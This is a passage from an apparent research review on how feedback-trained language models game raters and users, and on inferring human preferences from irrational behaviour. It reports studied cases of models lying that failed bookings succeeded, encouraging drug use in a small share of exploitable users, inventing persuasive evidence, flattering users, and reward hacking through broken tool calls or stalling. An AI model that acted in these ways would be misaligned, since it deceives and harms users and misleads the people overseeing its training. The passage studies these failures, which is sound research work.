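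But being able to influence the next reward model does not by itself give a policy an incentive to do so. In the usual procedure, training rewards an answer based on its score from the current reward model, not on whether it makes the next one give higher scores. In this respect, an RLHF policy is like the diamond collector that plans as if its goals will never change. Deliberate rigging would require something more, such as a training objective that adds up rewards across several rounds of retraining, or a policy that has come to plan for reward that far ahead.

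Learning from user feedback gives a system a more direct way to gain by influencing its teacher. A paid annotator usually reads a finished answer, while a user may click thumbs-up after an hour of conversation with the system. If training applies that click as a reward to the whole conversation, it also rewards whatever the system said early on to put the user in an approving mood. The system can gain from this influence without retraining or long-range planning, because the influence and the reward both fall within a single episode.

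Researchers looking for manipulation therefore have to distinguish between the routes. Raters who approve a bad answer because they missed an error have been misled, but their standards may not have changed. To detect rigging, researchers would need to find that reading the system's answers had changed how raters judge other work, and that a reward model trained on their new ratings was easier for the system to satisfy. They would also need a comparison group of raters who had read answers from another source, since people's standards drift for many reasons.

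## Have feedback-trained models manipulated raters and users?

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that only seemed to be grasping an object. This was an early case of feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater instead of doing the task well. For language models, the evidence depends heavily on who does the rating. Paid annotators follow guidelines, and the model usually has no information about them. Users rate a product while using it for their own purposes, often with a single tap and after telling it a lot about themselves.

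### An experiment with simulated users

User ratings appeal to developers because they are free and keep arriving. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from such ratings. They simulated the users with other language models because using real people would have been costly and, for some topics, ethically doubtful.

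The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation then made replies like the approved ones more probable and those like the rejected ones less so. Unlike standard RLHF, this method doesn't need pairs of outputs to compare, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The next round used new conversations with the updated model.

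There were four kinds of conversation, each only one or two exchanges long:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong temptation, such as taking drugs, and gives better ratings to replies that support it.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
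- A user asks a political question whose wording gives away their own opinion.

The model behaved well at first, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds, its behavior had changed. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical tips. When a booking failed, the booking assistant told users it had gone through, carried on as if there had been no error, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. When users asked for advice, the model left out the harms of what they were considering, and many more of them went ahead. It also began endorsing even extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

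Few people would expect most users with a drug problem to reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. Exploitable users rewarded encouragement, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even without notes describing the exploitable users as gullible.

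This policy earns the most thumbs-up because treating everyone the same way would lose ratings from one group or the other. It is also hard to detect. A developer who randomly sampled 100 conversations would expect to see about two with exploitable users. The model also scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy).

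Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples to every round of training, up to 75% of the data. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful, but its benchmark scores improved, which could have reassured a developer. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant talked users out of booking more often, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

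### What simulated users can and cannot show

The experiment showed that if some users reward harmful replies and can be identified from what they write, an ordinary training method can produce a model that picks out those users and exploits them, even if nobody intends it. The speed of the change is informative because the model started with safety training and could learn only from replies it happened to produce.

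The experiment could not measure how many real users reward such replies, because the researchers set the proportion in advance. They acknowledged that the advice conversations were unrealistic, but argued that the 2% result made realism less important, since a small minority of exploitable users is enough to produce the behaviour. This argument works if those users write in recognisably different ways in real life. The simulation also ended before its users could suffer any consequences. A real traveller would find at the airport that there was no ticket, and might stop using the product. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

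### Paid evaluators and a disputed result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at about the same time, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators to test whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing when it is wrong. One task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program.

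The researchers hired 35 people, including teachers, writers and editors, to judge the answers, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. Those judging answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage, though most people would have needed more than ten minutes to read all of it. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

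| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: reward model trained on evaluations of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers: reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot comparison site | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

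Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the first reward model, and approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. To make this comparison fair, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The evaluators' comments helped explain the change. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained one made up evidence that sounded relevant, such as economic statistics. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator soon found the error.

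A further experiment suggested that the flawed reward was responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct outputs, correctness rose and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. The comparison is imperfect for the question-answering task, because this reward did not reward persuasive arguments.

Only the evaluators in the table's first row received instructions from researchers on how to judge the task, and they had no time limit. Visitors to a public website cast the votes behind the second reward model, and the programming reward came from automatic tests, which Wen and colleagues selected to imitate their evaluators. The study therefore provides narrower evidence about annotator feedback than its title suggests, even setting aside later criticism of the experiments.

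### What the re-examination found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the experiment behind this work, which they had set out to build on. All three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users.

They first reran the question-answering task with the original code. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 57%, so the trained model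 had almost no room to improve by answering correctly.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues complained that the original paper does not disclose this. An appendix to that paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but a reader could take the omission for shorthand, because the same list also omits the passage from the main model's input.

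They then repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original study, it had stayed at about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and the new prompting but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model learned so little. But the reward hacking from the original set-up, where reward rose and accuracy fell, did not return. The older model or its prompting must therefore have contributed to it, which contradicts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible. Their narrow definition of hacking also excludes a model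 that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance, though such a model would still fit Wen's description of becoming more convincing without becoming more correct.

The original researchers stood by their claim. They replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They also argued that common training software shortens long inputs, that companies with less computing power may have the same problem, and that whether a failure is intended is a matter of degree. The first reply is weak, because their own evaluators had the passage and could look up a quotation in it, even in three minutes, while the reward model had no passage to check.

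The re-examination repaired only one of the three settings and included no new study with human evaluators. It found that the code for the programming setting also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. It did not test whether fixing these problems removes the effect. Even in the repaired setting, nobody has measured how convincing the wrong answers are, so a model that is right 72% of the time could still fool more people with the other 28% of its answers.

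The criticism also affects the study with simulated users. Williams and colleagues cited Wen's results as evidence that real people can be misled in the same way. They reasoned that annotators should be harder to game than users, so Wen's numbers were probably a conservative estimate. That argument is now much weaker, and the best evidence about real users comes from products.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

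On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

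OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

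This is strong evidence that OpenAI trained a widely used product on user ratings and that the product flattered users, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Using paid annotators instead might not have prevented the problem, because they may also favour agreement.

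Before release, the update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users liked the update. It thus used the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model as evidence that the training had worked. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

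### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o episode lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI message would receive a heart, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained largely on annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

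Giving hearts moderate weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and giving them heavy weight raised it by 28%. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the score from the helpfulness model trained on annotators' feedback fell by 4% with moderate weight and by 16% with heavy weight.

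The models also began to say goodbye too much. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of the models' messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate weight on hearts and 2.8% with heavy weight. When one user typed gibberish, the version with heavy weight said goodbye over and over.

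If the extra goodbyes were also twice as likely as average to earn a heart, they would explain only about 7% of the 28% rise. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which Han and colleagues regarded as the main change and some users may simply have liked. The experiment shows that training on real users' reactions can produce gaming in a live product, though the gaming in this case was trivial.

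### Evidence from 2026

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two more cases at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and retrains the model as often as every five hours.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose it would succeed at a task one time in five, with success worth +1 and failure −1. A proper attempt would score −0.6 on average, while a broken call would score nothing. Training therefore made proper attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

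In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalise code that Composer had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

Both cases are feedback gaming in a deployed product, but neither involved changing anyone's mind. Composer exploited the rules that turned users' behaviour into rewards, and its broken tool calls probably displeased users. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This is convincing for code, which soon fails if it is wrong. In tests with users, people kept Composer's edits slightly more often after this kind of training and sent fewer dissatisfied replies. The argument is less convincing for marriage advice, because the user may never learn that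 it was bad.

Ratings from Claude's users suggest that this difference matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones that might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements on their behalf or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief, without noticing the harm, also did better than average. Those in which users had acted on the model's words, and often regretted it, did much worse.

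Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. The reward model therefore lacked the bias in users' ratings, but it did not steer selection away from disempowering answers either.

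These results concern incentives and do not show that Claude had learned to manipulate anyone. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. Even the most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

### Flattery with and without a plan

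A model can learn to flatter people without planning to, just as the robot hand learned to fool its raters, because training reinforces whatever people approve. Manipulation is strategic only if the model predicts how an answer will affect someone's judgement and chooses the answer for that reason, as the agent Armstrong imagined in 2015 would.

Reinforcement can explain all the cases from products without assuming that the models planned anything. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that broken calls would go unpunished, but the rule for discarding examples would have had the same effect on a model that knew nothing about it. The same is true of Meta's goodbyes and, as far as anyone has shown, GPT-4o's flattery.

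The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of its users is harder to classify. It picked up clues about a person and adjusted its behaviour to suit that person's weakness, which is part of what people usually mean by manipulation. But it could simply have learned in training to associate certain kinds of user with certain kinds of answer, without predicting how those users would react.

Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, to see whether it was following a plan. The reasoning nearly always presented the model's actions as being for the user's good, even when that meant misreading the situation. It often supported deceiving people for their supposed benefit, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Although this resembles strategy, training had not used written reasoning, and other research has found that such reasoning may not reflect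 how a model reached its answer. Williams and colleagues described much of it as motivated reasoning, a justification for behaviour that training had already rewarded.

A better test would change what the user can find out. Researchers could tell the trained booking assistant that the airline will email the user within a minute if the booking has failed. A model that lies because it expects to get away with it should then report the error, while one that has only learned a habit of announcing success should keep doing so. Researchers would need to try several such changes, because an unfamiliar detail in the prompt might also interrupt a habit.

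The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work, but less than one might expect. After the filter stopped the booking assistant from lying, the assistant discouraged more people from booking. It may have planned this as its next-best option, or training may have reinforced whichever rewarded behaviour the filter let through. In either case, developers who block one trick at a time may face a series of new ones.

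### Annotators and users compared

Williams and colleagues identified one reason why annotators should be harder to exploit than users. A model that knows nothing about its rater can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, while one that talks to its rater can adapt to that person's weaknesses. Some annotators do talk to the model they are rating, so they lose part of this protection.

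Users often find out how a response turned out, which gives them an advantage over annotators. A programmer knows within the hour whether an edit worked, while an annotator who only reads the code may miss the fault. User feedback is therefore most useful when results arrive quickly and affect the user. It is least reliable when a pleasant answer is satisfying in itself, as in the companionship conversations where Meta's hearts increased most.

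The prediction that models would learn to mislead their raters has proved partly correct for annotator feedback. The robot hand is a clear case, but it was simulated. For language models, the main study with human evaluators had serious faults in its question-answering task, and nobody has corrected and repeated its programming task. Nobody has demonstrated strategic manipulation of annotators, and none of these studies was designed to test for it.

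The prediction held up better for user feedback. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned about training on quick signals such as whether a user seems happy. Meta's randomised comparison shows a real product learning to win approval while becoming somewhat less helpful, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a similar failure on a much larger scale. These cases bear out the milder version of the prediction. The more alarming version, in which a system deceives people or seeks out vulnerable ones, is only partly borne out, because it has appeared only in simulations whose designers expected it. No one has tested whether such a system would do this as part of a plan.

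Researchers could settle the dispute about annotators by repeating Wen's study with a current model. They would give the full passage to the model, the reward model and every human judge. Paid annotators working under ordinary time limits would supply all the comparisons for the reward model. The researchers would save copies of the model at several stages of training, and new evaluators would judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The key measure would be how often these evaluators approve wrong answers to questions that every copy gets wrong. Using the same questions for every copy matters because, as a model improves, its remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where errors are more difficult to spot.

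The comparison would be a second model trained on true correctness and rewarded for clear arguments. If approval of wrong answers rises steadily with training on annotators' comparisons, and much less for the second model, annotator feedback trains models to mislead. If approval of wrong answers stays level while accuracy improves, the original result for question answering was probably caused by the missing text. Giving some annotators unlimited time would show whether any remaining effect comes from haste.

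## Wrong assumptions about human rationality

A hurried annotator who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake, whether or not training made the answer misleading. Even without a machine's influence, people put off work they care about, misjudge risks and like to hear that they are right. A value learner has to separate such mistakes from preferences, and some of the most pessimistic results in the early theory concern whether it can.

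### Unlimited data is not enough

In a 2015 essay, Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this idealised version was far from solved.

Machine learning usually progresses by making predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. A perfect model of a town planner would design the same town as the planner, with the same blunders. To do better on the planner's behalf, a machine has to distinguish the blunders from the decisions that reflected what the planner wanted. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He doubted that science would supply one, because people are not rational agents with a little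 noise added. The principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is most likely reproductive success, which is not what a value learner is meant to learn.

He made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thought driving from one place to another was such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably wasn't. He wrote of the narrow approach, "So far this has been good enough."

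### Preferences and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They modelled a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's policy, π = p(R). The learner knows π and has to find p and R.

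Take someone who always orders tea and never coffee. They may like tea and choose well. They may hate tea and reliably pick whatever they like least. They may also have no preference and order tea from habit. All three people place the same orders. In general, for any planner p one can define an opposite planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

If the opposite planner has the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel, and the behaviour is again p(R) = π. A rational person who wants R and an anti-rational person who wants −R therefore act alike in every situation. A learner can resolve most of the other ambiguities in IRL that matter by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments, but it can't resolve this one by watching. Every possible reward function also fits the behaviour if the planner ignores rewards and always produces π.

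A machine that acts on such evidence can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann applied a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under at least one of the reward functions that fit the evidence.

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference would help here, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Any such program needs only one more short step to output the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The habit explanation is almost as simple as the behaviour, because it only adds a reward of zero. Another explanation,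 also almost as simple, gives the person a point for doing whatever they actually do. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of each human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the sensible explanation is longer, but they left this as a conjecture. The results they did prove assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone can invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest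 program.

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and, despite the theorem, hoped that a learner with a few of them could infer the rest from data. Even a weak one, such as that people usually like what they choose, would rule out the tea drinker who hates tea.

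### Mistakes that look like wishes

A learner can make a sensible assumption about human rationality and still draw silly conclusions. Steinhardt and Evans gave several examples in a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. When someone else keeps forgetting a password and has to reset it, the learner infers that they enjoy resetting it.

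Their most detailed example is a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, that takes 1 unit of effort. Two learners observe her and estimate how much she values finishing. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains nothing. The first learner assumed that Alice chose rationally, with some random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the last possible day, it inferred that her behaviour had been very noisy and returned to roughly its initial estimate. The second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate effort, and it never assigned a high probability to finishing mattering so little to her.

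More accurate prediction may not correct such errors. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could do better, but small faults elsewhere could bring its accuracy below 99%, and training would then favour the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans accepted that the details of how someone works might reveal the goal. But they were cautious, because simple statistical models of language had long predicted the next word better than models built on grammar.

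### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can list all the ways in which people err, a machine might learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, and the others had one of five biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers used a neural network as a model of the planner to infer rewards from behaviour. They then measured what share of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

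| What the learner assumed about people | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67% |
| They are noisily expert | 80% |
| Unknown biases, learned from other grids where the rewards were known | 90% |
| Unknown biases, learned by adjusting a perfect planner | 86% |
| Nothing | about 3% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned inaccurately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues recovered 98% of the reward with an exact planning algorithm and only about 87% with the network.

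The exact algorithm assumed perfect planning, which was false for all five biased people. Yet when those people made no random errors, it still recovered between 87% and 99% of the reward and beat the learned planners in every case. It recovered only 9% for a person who had no bias but made random errors. On these grids, ignoring random errors could therefore do far more harm than ignoring bias usually did. One possible reason, which Shah and colleagues suggested for a similar pattern among the networks, is that a biased person who ends up at the best square has shown the learner where it is, and the learner needs to know little else on these grids.

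A bias can even be informative if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards they prefer, so their path doesn't reveal their preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah called the noisily expert model a reasonable default because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. But it misinterprets mistakes that people make every time. Random error is unlikely to produce the same mistake so consistently, so the model fits the behaviour better by inferring that people wanted the result. By then Shah was not convinced that his paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. He expected a helpful system to read about its task, survey the people affected, and check its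 plans with them, and to get only a small part of its evidence by inferring goals from behaviour.

### The rationality model inside RLHF

RLHF contains a model of human rationality, though it covers single choices rather than a person's whole life. The Bradley–Terry formula, which converts reward scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, treats the rater as the same noisy expert that IRL assumes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the preference model and the rationality model are the same formula under different names. Hadfield-Menell was also first author of the earlier CIRL paper.

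The formula scores every answer on a single scale that all raters share, and it assumes that errors depend only on how far apart two answers' scores are. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. Each preference has odds of 1.5, which multiply to 2.25, so under the formula raters should prefer A to C 69% of the time. If they do so 50% or 90% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results.

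Purely random errors do little harm. Suppose raters would prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, but a tenth of the labels are reversed at random. The better answer then wins 74% of comparisons. Its lead in the reward model shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but it still ranks first, and more comparisons will make the estimate more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that if factors missing from the reward model's input affect raters' judgements of every answer independently and in the same way, then under mild conditions the model still ranks answers by their average value to raters.

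Systematic errors do not meet that condition. If raters tend to overrate confident answers, for example, their errors favour those answers over others, and collecting more comparisons makes the reward model fit that bias more closely.

### When raters want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them prefer responses without information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

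As with the rater who overlooked the occasional high value of some actions, comparisons favour the option that is usually better, even when another is better on average. If 80% of students were well-off, and the information reduced value by 1 unit for each of them but added 10 units for each low-income student, it would add 1.2 units on average and still lose 80% of comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when all pairs of answers are equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A wins only 51% of its comparisons. B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 74.5%. The reward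 model therefore puts B first, and would do so even if the 51 raters cared a lot about getting A and the other 49 hardly cared.

No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value of each answer, however much data it has, because here too the missing information isn't in the data. It is less clear what developers should do. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it meant catering to the most extreme people. They also note that under the Borda count, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

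In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels favour the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. The training data did not include which instruction the labeller had followed. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, one safe and one harmful. The model trained on all the labels scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 52% for the model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4% for the one trained only on the harmlessness labels, though that last model was useless at judging helpfulness.

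They then trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. The range tended to be wide where the two kinds of label conflicted. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A better model of the raters did help, although the choice to resolve conflicts in favour of caution could not have come from the data alone. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

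### How a small bias becomes a large one

Sycophancy is the best-studied result of a bias that many raters share. By 2022, Perez and colleagues had reported it in language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues later found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Most of this work was observational and did not explain how biased ratings made models sycophantic.

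Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answered this for an idealised form of RLHF. Let s be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β when β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. Training then multiplies the relative odds of each answer by e^(s·r), where r is its reward. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Their theorem is

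E_new[g] − E_old[g] = Cov_old(g, e^(s·r)) / E_old[e^(s·r)]

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. Cov_old is the covariance between agreement and weight across the old model's answers. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when the old model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight than its answers overall.

Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, which again gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the old model agrees half the time and the strength s is 1, a correction gets a weight of 1 and an agreeing answer a weight of 1.5. The average weight is 1.25 and the covariance is 0.125, so agreement rises by 0.125/1.25, or 10 percentage points, to 60%, which reproduces the raters' bias. In this example, any s above 1 exaggerates that bias. If s is 5, an agreeing answer gets a weight of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and agreement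 rises to about 88%.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, a strength of 5 would raise this to about 7%. Training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that already knows the right answer and nearly always gives it.

The example assumes that every agreeing answer has the same 60% chance of beating every correction. Suppose instead that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction two times in three, and the rest are so bad that they win once in a thousand. Agreement still wins 60% of comparisons, but its average reward is now slightly lower than that of correction. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the model agree a little less often. But at a strength of 1 it would agree 64% of the time, because training would favour the plausible agreeing answers and nearly eliminate the bad ones.

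Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of several ordinary responses made sycophancy more common on those questions, and less common on the others, as the number of responses grew.

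The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. One set of responses came from a model instructed to be supportive, so the two sets may also have differed in tone. Some of the measured preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. The choice among several responses is better evidence, because those responses came from a model with no such instructions. The flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update is also consistent with this mechanism.

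Shapira and colleagues derived a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would hold agreement at 50% however strong the optimisation. But developers first need a reliable way to recognise that a belief is false and that an answer endorses it, and if raters could do this consistently, there would be much less bias to correct.

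### How firm are the ratings?

All of this assumes that raters have preferences for a reward model to learn. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of theirs, using a psychology method called choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. In 91% of these 200 cases, they did not object. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

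The result mainly undermines the idea that annotators' explanations can confirm their ratings. It does not show that 91% of participants' choices were arbitrary, because the switch came after they had chosen. They may have had good reasons and forgotten them, or noticed the switch and kept quiet. Some awareness of the switches was shown by 40% of participants, often only in a questionnaire afterwards. A more direct sign of weak preferences is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

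Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them, depending on the model, halved the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so Wu concluded that developers who check only accuracy could miss serious corruption. The warning is fair, but a small drop is also expected if random errors shrink the scores without changing their order. Errors did far more damage when they were concentrated in pairs with close scores. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Real annotators probably make most of their errors on close pairs.

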